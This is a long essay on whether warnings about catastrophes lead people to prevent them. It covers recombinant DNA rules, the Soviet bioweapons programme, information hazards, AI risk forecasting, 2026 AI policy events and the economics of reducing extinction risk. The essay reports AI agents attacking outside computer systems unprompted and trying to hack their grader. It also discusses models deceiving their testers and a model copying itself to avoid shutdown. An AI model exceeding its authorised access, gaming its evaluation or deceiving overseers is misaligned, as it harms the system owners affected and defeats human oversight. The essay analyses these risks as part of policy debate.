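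When people heed a warning, they usually can't see what would have happened otherwise. Here there is a fairly good test, because the American authorities began to relax their rules within a few years. If the precautions had been containing a serious danger, accidents should have followed. Biologists have since done an enormous number of these experiments without causing the epidemics that people feared. Researchers also put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, exposed mice to the bacteria, and found that this was much less infectious than the virus itself. The fear about ordinary gene-splicing was therefore mostly a false alarm. This is weaker evidence about the few experiments that stayed restricted.

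The false alarm also did little harm. Insulin from engineered bacteria reached patients in 1982. Zhu is right that it would have been premature to ban gene cloning long before anyone used it to make insulin, but the scientists at Asilomar chose a pause and adjustable precautions over a ban. Some Japanese researchers worry that rules are hard to remove once made, which has been more true for genetically modified crops than for laboratory work.

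Scientists were able to relax the rules on recombinant DNA because they could test the danger on a small scale. A mirror bacterium able to live outside the laboratory would itself be the danger, so scientists can't safely run the equivalent experiment. They can still study parts of the question, for example by testing how ordinary bacteria grow on mirror nutrients, and the results might justify looser limits.

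### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins except in types and quantities that have a peaceful purpose. But the treaty has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Inspection would also have been difficult, because a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. Governments negotiated over an inspection system from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial secrets.

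President Richard Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The United States had nuclear weapons and little need for biological ones, and some of Nixon's advisers worried that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Soviet leaders knew much the same about what the weapons could do, but drew the opposite conclusion. In the early 1970s the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov helped persuade them that the new genetics could produce better weapons and that their country was falling behind. This also brought money to Soviet biology, which had suffered from decades of political interference.

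Soon after signing the convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that secretly worked on weapons. Including the military laboratories, the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but had no proof until President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. Researchers who then mapped the victims found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

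Many Soviet officials apparently believed that the United States was cheating too. The Americans had announced their decision publicly and turned their main weapons laboratory over to cancer research, but this did not convince these officials. American intelligence may even have encouraged the suspicion by using double agents to pass on false reports of continuing weapons work.

The Soviet biological weapons programme weakens the assumption that nobody would want mirror life as a weapon. According to Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, the programme produced smallpox for use in war, although it spreads from person to person and could have come back to Soviet cities. The Soviet Union had a smallpox vaccine, while no country has a vaccine against mirror bacteria. But Kalra and colleagues warn that somebody might build mirror life, mistakenly believing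 it could be controlled as a weapon.

### Whether to publish a warning

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from spreading true information. Telling people that something is possible, or that their enemies fear it, can sometimes create such a risk even without instructions. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote in a memo that the group had become aware of biological weapons only when its enemies kept saying how easily people could make them. Al-Qaeda then tried to start a programme but got nowhere, which suggests that it is much easier to become interested in such weapons than to become able to make them.

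A warning can therefore attract attackers while helping defenders. Suppose that two groups would try to build some weapon without any publicity, and that each has a 1% chance of success. The total risk is about 2%. Suppose that a public warning attracts four more groups, but also leads governments to control the necessary materials. The result depends on how well the controls work:

- If they cut each group's chance to 0.2%, the total risk falls to 6 × 0.2% = 1.2%.
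- If they only cut it to 0.5%, the total risk rises to 6 × 0.5% = 3%.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But publishing is clearly more likely to help when most of the danger comes from people who mean no harm. Mirror life in 2019 was a good example, since its most likely creators were well-meaning scientists who did not realise it was dangerous. They worked in several countries, and nobody could have warned them all in private. Kalra and colleagues add that secrecy isn't feasible when the materials and skills are so widespread, and that it creates suspicion between countries. The Soviet reaction to Nixon's decision shows that openness may not end that suspicion, particularly if one side's spies are working against it.

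Discretion makes more sense for details that would help an attacker and that few defenders need. In 2011 two teams of researchers altered bird flu viruses so that they could spread through the air between ferrets, and an American advisory board asked the journals to leave out the methods. In March 2012, after the researchers had revised the papers, the board reversed its advice entirely for one and mostly for the other, and both appeared in full. Part of the problem was that nobody had a workable way to give the details only to scientists with a good reason to see them. The viruses also existed before the debate about publication began. Imperiale and Casadevall find it reassuring that the debate about mirror life has started well before any dangerous experiment, while there is still very little to keep secret.

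## Advanced artificial intelligence

The biologists who might have built mirror bacteria gave up the goal once they understood the danger, but the people who build advanced AI have kept building it while warning about its dangers for years. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading companies, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. All three have since released far more powerful models.

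One of their main worries is that somebody will build an AI much more capable than people, with goals its makers did not intend, and then lose control of it. Researchers call the work of giving an AI the intended goals "alignment". The RAND study and the 2022 forecasting tournament addressed how hard it would be for such an AI to kill everyone. Two writers instead considered how hard people would try to prevent it, and they reached nearly opposite conclusions.

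### Two forecasts of how people would react

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Seventy-five percent of the students who were alone reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two accomplices who ignored it. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI, suggested that the students were more afraid of looking foolish than of wasting effort. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

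Yudkowsky argued that no event would do the same for artificial general intelligence. Leading scientists said they would believe it was near when they could see how to build it, or when their work no longer felt difficult, and by then it would be almost finished. The *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) of MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky works, quotes his essay's conclusion that people who wait for an alarm will, in the best case, act too late to help much and, in the average case, "not act at all until after it’s essentially over".

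Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, replied in November 2023 that many stories about AI disasters wrongly assumed an inattentive humanity. In one such story, from 2022, somebody uses AI to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and the public forgets AI disasters as quickly as oil spills. Schubert, who named sleepwalk bias, had found this implausible because people understand oil spills and don't expect each one to lead to something worse, but they would expect that of a new technology that grew more powerful every year.

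Barnett thought the events of 2023 supported Schubert's view. The American president had issued an order on AI safety, Britain had held an international summit and Congress had held hearings, all before AI had done much harm. Barnett expected such responses to continue because people think ahead, often listen to experts and naturally care about not being killed by AI. Barnett also expected AI to improve noticeably over several years, so researchers could show how it fails while the failures were still small.

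Barnett estimated a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt, before 2035, sensible rules for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Such rules might require companies to test a model in a realistic simulation, or to have a second AI check its answers for lies. Barnett conceded that governments might act forcefully and still hardly change the risk of extinction, because their rules could miss the hard part of the problem. But if deception turned out to be hard to catch, evidence of this would build up and regulators would adapt.

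That last step is the weakest part of Barnett's argument. Researchers can deliberately train small deceptive models and show how often tests fail to catch them, which would give regulators some evidence. But an AI that deceived its testers would look just like an honest one, so the most dangerous failures might produce no evidence until it was too late.

### What the sceptics and the worried disagreed about

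In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all of the concerned participants were experts in the field. For eight weeks they read, argued and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

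The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants said they had changed their estimates for reasons other than the arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Low expectations of the technology don't explain it either, since both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work.

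The institute found four main sources of disagreement, one of which was how well society would respond. The groups also disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, and whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI. Nobody measured how much each of these contributed. As a crude guide, suppose that they multiply together and contribute equally. The concerned estimate was about 167 times the sceptical one, so each source would account for a factor of:

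167^(1/4) ≈ 3.6

On that assumption, the two groups' estimates would still differ by a factor of about 46 even if they agreed completely about society's response. Sleepwalk bias may well make some people too gloomy about AI, but it would have to be enormous to explain most of this disagreement.

The groups also needed different kinds of evidence to change their minds. The concerned participants were willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics mostly distrusted such arguments but said that real demonstrations would change their views, such as independent testers finding a model that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. If most politicians are like the sceptics, explaining the danger to them will achieve little until AI does something alarming. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds, as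 one would expect from Yudkowsky's smoke-filled room.

### What had happened by December 2026

The first policy Barnett had cited, President Joe Biden's order of October 2023, made companies tell the government about safety tests of their most powerful models. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. The new government was not worried enough about the danger to keep the rules its predecessor had made in response to it.

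In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to hack the program that was grading their work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), described the episode that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that it hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He had thought that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, but he now called for the whole industry to slow down.

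According to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that evening. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips, had already objected. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed two months earlier, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help develop ways to slow automated AI research worldwide.

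Barnett and Schubert were therefore right about attention. An incident with no casualties had a much larger effect than an equally costly oil spill would have, and people in the industry could express alarm without looking foolish. But people in a smoky room know where the exit is and lose nothing by leaving, whereas executives who agree that AI is moving too fast still disagree about what to do, and whoever stops first may lose a fortune.

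The order of events also counts against one of Barnett's reasons. People had heard theoretical warnings for years, but they reacted most strongly after AI agents had attacked real systems. This seems closer to the late, forceful response to Covid-19 than to thinking ahead. The attacks served as a warning because the agents were clumsy enough for people to notice them.

Governments and companies have acted, but little of what they have done so far is backed by law. Parekh writes that in June 2026 the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. In September six companies signed a one-page White House accord that Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as self-regulation, with outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. *White House says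 AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have until 31 December to hire the auditors. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to the comparison with banking, where supervisors also work inside companies, arguing that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them severely.

Congress has moved quickly in what it proposes and slowly in what it passes. A draft in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By December there were three serious bills, none of which would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

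| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations evaluate models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Companies need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside companies, and the government can limit how fast capabilities grow |

All three would let the government block dangerous models, but Congress has not passed any of them. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into force. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those parts would start in mid-2028, well after the period in which Amodei feared that a swarm could take over the internet. The emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately. Barnett's forecast about rules on deception still has eight years to come true.

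Companies don't always act when their own staff warn them of danger. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said the company will delay selling shares to the public until it can "make confident safety decisions". But postponing a share sale doesn't slow research, and OpenAI was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

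### How much time the delays buy

Anthropic has gone further and voluntarily postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described the delay on 30 November and proposed principles for legislation. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its files, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that more than 100 technical employees were moving from work on capabilities to safety-related projects.

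Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may well hurt Anthropic, but that isn't a measure of how much it slows the arrival of dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model of how AI speeds up its own development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in this model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The postponement is so short mainly because the company's research continues while the training run is on hold.

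Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new leading model to help improve later ones, and Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same AI Futures model to estimate the effect on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability:

| Measure | What it postpones | By how much | Estimate by |
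|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

A 14-day wait can delay superintelligence by more than 14 days because it applies to every new model, but the total delay is less than the sum of the waits. Häggström (2026) supposes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that there will be six more generations of models. Six waits would add up to 84 days, more than twice the estimate in the table. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is shorter because researchers carry on working during each wait with the previous model,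 which is only slightly worse.

Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In the Gould and Bostock estimates each day of a 60-day wait buys 2.1 days of delay, so a whole year would take a wait of at least:

365 ÷ 2.1 ≈ 174 days

It would probably take longer, because longer waits produce less delay per day of waiting. A 14-day wait produces 2.6 days of delay per day of waiting.

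All these figures come from one model of something that has never happened, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland's group also favours a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect its most powerful model from theft, that could matter more than a longer delay in which nobody did anything useful. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had simply reached a convenient gap between training runs. Outsiders can't easily tell, which is a good argument for letting independent evaluators work inside these companies.

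### Racing because of the danger

People sometimes help create a danger because they are worried about it. OpenAI's founders started the company in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google, which had bought DeepMind, to develop advanced AI safely. In 2021 Amodei and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, again with safety as a main purpose. Both times, concern about AI led to another company building it. Information hazards usually involve people who want to cause harm or are careless about it, but these founders wanted to prevent it.

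Critics object that Anthropic is competing, mainly against OpenAI, in the race it warns about. Häggström compares this to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In his comparison, Amodei's proposals would slow the car to about 85 km/h, but the driver ought to stop.

Amodei's main reason for building AI is that the size of the risk depends on how companies build it. Anthropic tries to start what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to avoid losing employees and customers. Recruits tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and those companies then become more interested in that practice. Amodei also argues that stopping would let authoritarian states build AI first. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), Anthropic has said that a pause by one laboratory would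 only change who was in front.

Whether a careful company helps depends on how much it speeds up the others. A comment on StanislavKrym's post supposes that the risk of disaster is about 20% if a careful company leads and 40% if another does. Suppose also that joining the race gives the careful company an even chance of leading. The risk then falls from 40% to:

½ × 20% + ½ × 40% = 30%

But a new competitor also makes everyone hurry. If the extra haste multiplies both risks by 1.2, the total is 36%, and joining was still worthwhile. If it multiplies them by 1.5, the total is 45%, and the careful company has made things worse. Joining breaks even if haste raises both risks by a third. Nobody knows the real numbers, and a founder who believes in the company will tend to be optimistic about them.

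Amodei acknowledges that while a leading company can pull its rivals further towards good practice, being ahead also accelerates the field. Anthropic's argument about pausing alone is reasonable, since customers and researchers would probably move to its rivals, but it supports keeping up with them and not getting ahead. The stories about recruits come from Anthropic itself, and they don't show how its rivals would have behaved if it had never existed.

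A lot of money is also at stake. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a public share sale set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion, while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Karpf argues that Amodei's moral concerns cannot be reconciled with his self-interest, and notes that they were not enough to delay the share sale. In October *Politico* published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act at the time, and said it might make dangerous releases harder to block than they already were. Amodei's November proposals are tougher, and would let the government block internal training as well as releases.

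*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, found that a race can also become more dangerous as teams learn more about one another's progress. In its model, teams could go faster by taking fewer precautions, and a team that knew a rival was just ahead could see that dropping a few might be enough to win. However, this finding concerns knowledge of competitors rather than of the danger, and the teams in the model could not make agreements.

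Real companies and governments can, at least in principle. The employees say in their statement that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. This is a coordination problem, like carbon dioxide emissions, and more warnings will not solve it unless they make people willing to agree on limits and check that others keep to them. Amodei wants democratic countries to set a pace together and to seek agreement with China while restricting its access to chips. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic slowdown would not be enough. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible, mainly to buy time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate.

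Lifland is probably right that slowing down for many years would require China's agreement. The dispute is over whether such a long slowdown is necessary, and Amodei's second essay gives little evidence that it isn't. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei mostly asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

### Losing control slowly

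People could also lose control without any AI seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI fills these roles better and more cheaply, people lose that leverage. Companies hire fewer people, and governments come to depend more on taxing AI businesses than wages. Those businesses then gain influence over the law, which they can use to remove rules that kept people involved. Eventually, people might be unable to change course even if nearly all of them wanted to.

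None of this requires an AI that lies or wants anyone dead, so a test for deception would not detect it. It also has the usual features of a slow danger. If people's influence shrank by 3% a year, no single year would feel like a disaster, but after 50 years they would have lost more than three-quarters of it:

0.97^50 ≈ 0.22

Each step would also benefit whoever took it. A company that replaces its accountants with AI saves money, and a company that refuses may go bankrupt without changing the outcome.

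The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration took the long-term danger fairly seriously. Their median probability of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years was 30%, compared with 40% for the concerned group. Severe harm included extinction, a large fall in population and very low well-being. The two groups disagreed much more about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Much of the sceptics' optimism about this century therefore comes from expecting change to be slow. Four centuries would give people plenty of time to notice the danger, but ozone loss and climate change show that noticing a slow change is often easier than acting on it. Even Barnett, who expected governments to deal with deceptive AI, thought hardly anyone was seriously addressing the danger that AI systems' values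 would drift over the long term.

Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI safety at Redwood Research, has argued that gradual loss of control is implausible if people can align individual AI systems with their users' wishes at little extra cost. Shareholders would still own the companies and citizens could still vote, and their AI advisers would warn them if they were about to lose their influence.

This reply works well for people who own a lot of shares, but less well for those who live on their wages. An adviser can tell a redundant worker exactly what is happening, but that doesn't give the worker anything to bargain with. The adviser also can't stop a rival company or country from automating faster. Greenblatt's objection does, however, weaken the argument that the process would end in extinction. If a few thousand people kept control of the machines, they would presumably keep themselves alive,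 and the result would be an existential catastrophe only if everybody else was permanently powerless. For everyone to die, the owners would have to lose control too, and the machines would have to take land and energy that people needed to live.

Oil-rich countries provide a rough comparison. Political scientists have long argued that governments answer less to their citizens when they get their money from oil instead of taxes, though the evidence is disputed. Norway, a well-known exception, was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and its citizens kept control of the money. If AI has a similar effect, people would do better to secure their share of the income and their say in government while employers and governments still need them.

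## Whether knowing the risk makes it worth paying to reduce it

Slowing down AI would require sacrifices now, as would most other ways of reducing the risk of extinction. The argument that people avoid the disasters they see coming assumes they will think these sacrifices worthwhile. In a pre-pandemic interview quoted in Martin's *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, the philosopher William MacAskill said that even if Americans cared only about themselves, they should be willing to pay many trillions of dollars to cut their risk of extinction by one percentage point. He thought they would have to be very irrational to leave such a risk alone, which was one of his reasons for thinking existential risk fairly low.

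The calculation uses the value of a statistical life, which measures what people pay to make their own deaths slightly less likely. Economists estimate it from surveys, from sales of products such as smoke alarms, and from the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to save one life on average. American agencies use roughly that figure. For a one-point cut in a risk to 330 million people, it gives:

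330 million × 1% × $10 million = $33 trillion

That $33 trillion is about as much as the American economy produces in a year. The exact figure shouldn't be taken literally, because it comes to $100,000 per person, which most families couldn't pay, and because economists usually measure what people pay to avoid risks about 100 times smaller. But even if the figure were ten times too high, the country should still be willing to pay $3.3 trillion. People could also spread the full cost over 20 years, paying $5,000 each per year, or about 6% of what the economy produces per person.

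### What cost-benefit analysis recommends

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this reasoning to a specific programme. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

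They propose that the United States spend up to $400 billion over ten years. Most of it would go on pandemics, including prototype vaccines and a network that would watch wastewater for unfamiliar genetic material. Measures against nuclear war and AI disasters would cost perhaps $10 billion each. Shulman and Thornley think the whole package would cut the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, and they value the benefit to Americans as follows:

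1. The world will have fewer than nine billion people, so a catastrophe that kills five billion gives each American at least a five in nine chance of dying.
2. Cutting the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 points therefore cuts each American's risk by about 0.055 points. Among 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
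4. If the benefit comes only after ten years and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

So the package would be worth its cost, and about 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive. Under assumptions Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

The least certain number is the 0.1 points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That seems plausible, but it is a judgement and not a measurement. On their most cautious figures, the package stops being worthwhile if it cuts the risk by less than about 0.06 points. Their case for the pandemic measures alone is sturdier. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad happen about once a century.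 Cutting the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth:

0.2% × $16 trillion = $32 billion a year

The pandemic measures would cost less than that, and this argument doesn't require anybody to guess the probability of something that has never happened.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks what share of income, s, people should spend on making AI safer if they care only about their own lives. The answer depends on three things:

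s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests 0.01 as a low value. With a risk of 1%, and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption, multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so people should spend a little under 2% of their income. Jones's full model gives 15.8% on its central assumptions.

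Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. According to Gilson (2026), the best amount to spend averaged slightly more than 8% of the economy, but in about a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was negligible or spending did too little to reduce it. Knowing about even a large danger therefore gives people a reason to spend money on it only if they believe the spending would reduce it.

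### Leaving the bill to others

MacAskill's calculation treats the United States as if it were one person spending their own money. But a safer world is what economists call a public good, which people benefit from whether or not they contributed to it. Someone who spends a year campaigning for better pandemic defences gives up the whole year but gets only a tiny fraction of the benefit. Shulman and Thornley point out that working for a safer world is therefore in few people's interest, even though many would benefit from one.

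Countries face the same temptation. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, this is worth $646 billion to the United States, so the country would lose money by paying alone. If ten countries of the same size and wealth shared the cost, each would pay $100 billion and gain a net $546 billion. But a country that paid nothing while the other nine covered the cost would gain the full $646 billion. Each would therefore like the others to pay, as in climate negotiations, and if enough of them refuse, nobody gets the protection.

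More awareness doesn't remove the temptation to let other countries pay. If all governments learned that the measure was worth twice as much as they had thought, each would want it more but would also gain more from letting the others pay for it. A large enough increase would help, though, because at some point one country would gain even if it paid the whole bill itself.

Shulman and Thornley blame the United States' failure to buy the $400 billion package on ignorance of the risks, the difficulty of imagining such a disaster, and politicians' lack of incentive to prevent it. Free riding between countries is not the main reason, because the package would be worth buying even if no other country contributed. Awareness would remove the ignorance, but it would improve politicians' incentives only if enough voters cared about the danger.

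### The Paradox of Doom

People who think they are in more danger might also have less reason to pay to reduce it. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that the prospect of extinction makes people impatient, and that impatient people invest less in preventing it.

Suppose that humanity has a chance M of going extinct each year, and that each person has a chance m of dying that year from something else. Someone alive today will still be alive in t years with probability (1 − M)^t × (1 − m)^t. If that person gets a benefit u(c_t) from consumption in year t, the expected benefit over a lifetime is:

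Σ (1 − M)^t (1 − m)^t u(c_t)

The symbol Σ means adding up all the years from now on. M and m have the same effect, because a selfish person who dies early loses the same future in either case.

Now suppose that people care about their descendants as much as themselves, and that births exactly replace ordinary deaths. The family then stays the same size for as long as humanity exists, and m drops out:

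Σ (1 − M)^t u(c_t)

Children offset ordinary mortality because people die at different times. When one family member dies, others are alive to use what that person saved and to have more children. This offset is only partial if people care about passing on their genes, since a child carries only half of each parent's genes. Extinction kills the whole family at once, so having more children gives no protection against it.

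The effect on long-term investment can be large. A benefit of 100 that arrives in fifty years is worth:

- 100 × 0.999^50 ≈ 95 if M is 0.1% a year
- 100 × 0.98^50 ≈ 36 if M is 2% a year

M in these formulas is the risk people believe they face, which may differ from the true risk. Growiec and Prettner therefore conclude that telling people about extinction risk may be counterproductive. They suggest this helps explain why societies spend too little on preventing climate change, pandemics and AI disasters.

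The discounting is correct, but it doesn't establish the conclusion, because the model covers how people value future consumption and not how much they should spend on prevention. A high M is a good reason not to plant an orchard, since there may be nobody to eat the fruit, but that reasoning doesn't apply well to spending that reduces M. Growiec and Prettner allow an exception if people believe that a measure would lower the risk of extinction, but every measure to prevent extinction is meant to do that. The paradox is also a much weaker argument against prevention that works soon, because a benefit of 100 that arrives in ten years is still worth 82 at a yearly risk of 2%.

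Six months earlier, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner had themselves found that a planner acting for the whole of society would be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid even small risks of extinction from AI.

### Whether the danger will last

The paradox holds in some cases. Suppose that the population is constant, each year of human life is worth u, and the yearly risk is M. The future is then worth u + (1 − M)u + (1 − M)²u + … = u/M. At a yearly risk of 2%, that is 50u. A lasting cut to 1.9% raises it to about 52.6u, a gain of 2.6u. A lasting cut from 0.2% to 0.1% raises it from 500u to 1,000u, a gain of 500u. The same cut of 0.1 percentage points is therefore worth about 190 times as much when the risk starts at 0.2% as when it starts at 2%.

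This comparison is a little unfair, since a cut of 0.1 points removes half of the smaller risk but only a twentieth of the larger one, and removing a twentieth is presumably cheaper. It also assumes that the danger goes on for ever. If people only have to get through one dangerous year, the gain is the cut in that year's risk multiplied by the value of the future afterwards:

| What the spending does | Gain if the risk is now 2% a year | Gain if it is now 0.2% a year |
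|---|---|---|
| Cuts the risk by 0.1 points every year | 2.6u | 500u |
| Halves the risk every year | 50u | 500u |
| Halves it this year only, and it then returns to its old level | 0.5u | 0.5u |
| Halves it this year only, and it is then 0.1% a year anyway | 10u | 1u |

Someone who learns that humanity is in danger may reasonably become either more or less willing to pay to reduce the risk, depending on how long they expect the danger to last. If the danger is about to pass, halving this year's risk is worth more when the risk is higher, because there is more to prevent and the future is just as long. If the risk is halved for a single year and then returns to its old level, the value of halving it doesn't depend on how high it was. A lasting reduction is worth less when the danger is greater.

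The paradox is also weaker for selfish people. If people have about 40 years left to live on average, m is 2.5%, and their own future is worth about 38u at an extinction risk of 0.1% and 22u at 2%. The higher risk reduces that value by less than half, because they were going to die anyway, compared with 95% for someone who cares equally about all future generations.

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, uses almost the same mathematics against philosophers who think that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable. Such philosophers often support their case with high estimates of the risk. Thorstad supposes that every century of human existence is worth v and carries the same risk r, which makes the future worth:

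v(1 − r) ÷ r

If every century has value v and the same risk r of humanity being destroyed, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. That is four centuries' worth of value at a risk of 20% per century, and 999 at 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains f × v, whatever r is, because doubling r doubles the danger people can remove but halves the length of the future they can expect to save. Even removing this century's risk completely would gain only the value of one extra century.

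Thorstad also considers what happens if later centuries are worth more than this one. Reducing the risk is then more valuable, but a high risk reduces that value even more sharply. Thorstad (2023) reaches the same conclusion across a range of assumptions in *High risk, low reward*.

Pessimists can escape the conclusion if humanity is passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", after which the risk will be low. Thorstad calculates the gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth, starting from 20%, if the risk eventually falls to 0.1% per century:

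| How long the danger lasts | Gain, in centuries of human existence |
|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 16 |
| 5 centuries | 8.3 |
| 10 centuries | 2.8 |
| 20 centuries | 0.4 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 |

Thorstad doubts that the period of danger will be short. Pessimists think the risk is high because technology has become so powerful, and future technology should be more powerful still. Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids, but natural risks like these are a tiny part of the total. Thorstad sets aside the possibility of advanced AI itself ending the danger, which is a large omission given how much of the risk many pessimists attribute to AI.

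Prevention can still be worth its cost to people alive today. A tenth of a century is ten years of life for everyone on Earth, which is small only compared with the astronomical values that Thorstad disputes. Shulman and Thornley's calculation doesn't depend on those values, since it counts only American lives and most of the benefit goes to people alive now.

### Whether richer societies buy more safety

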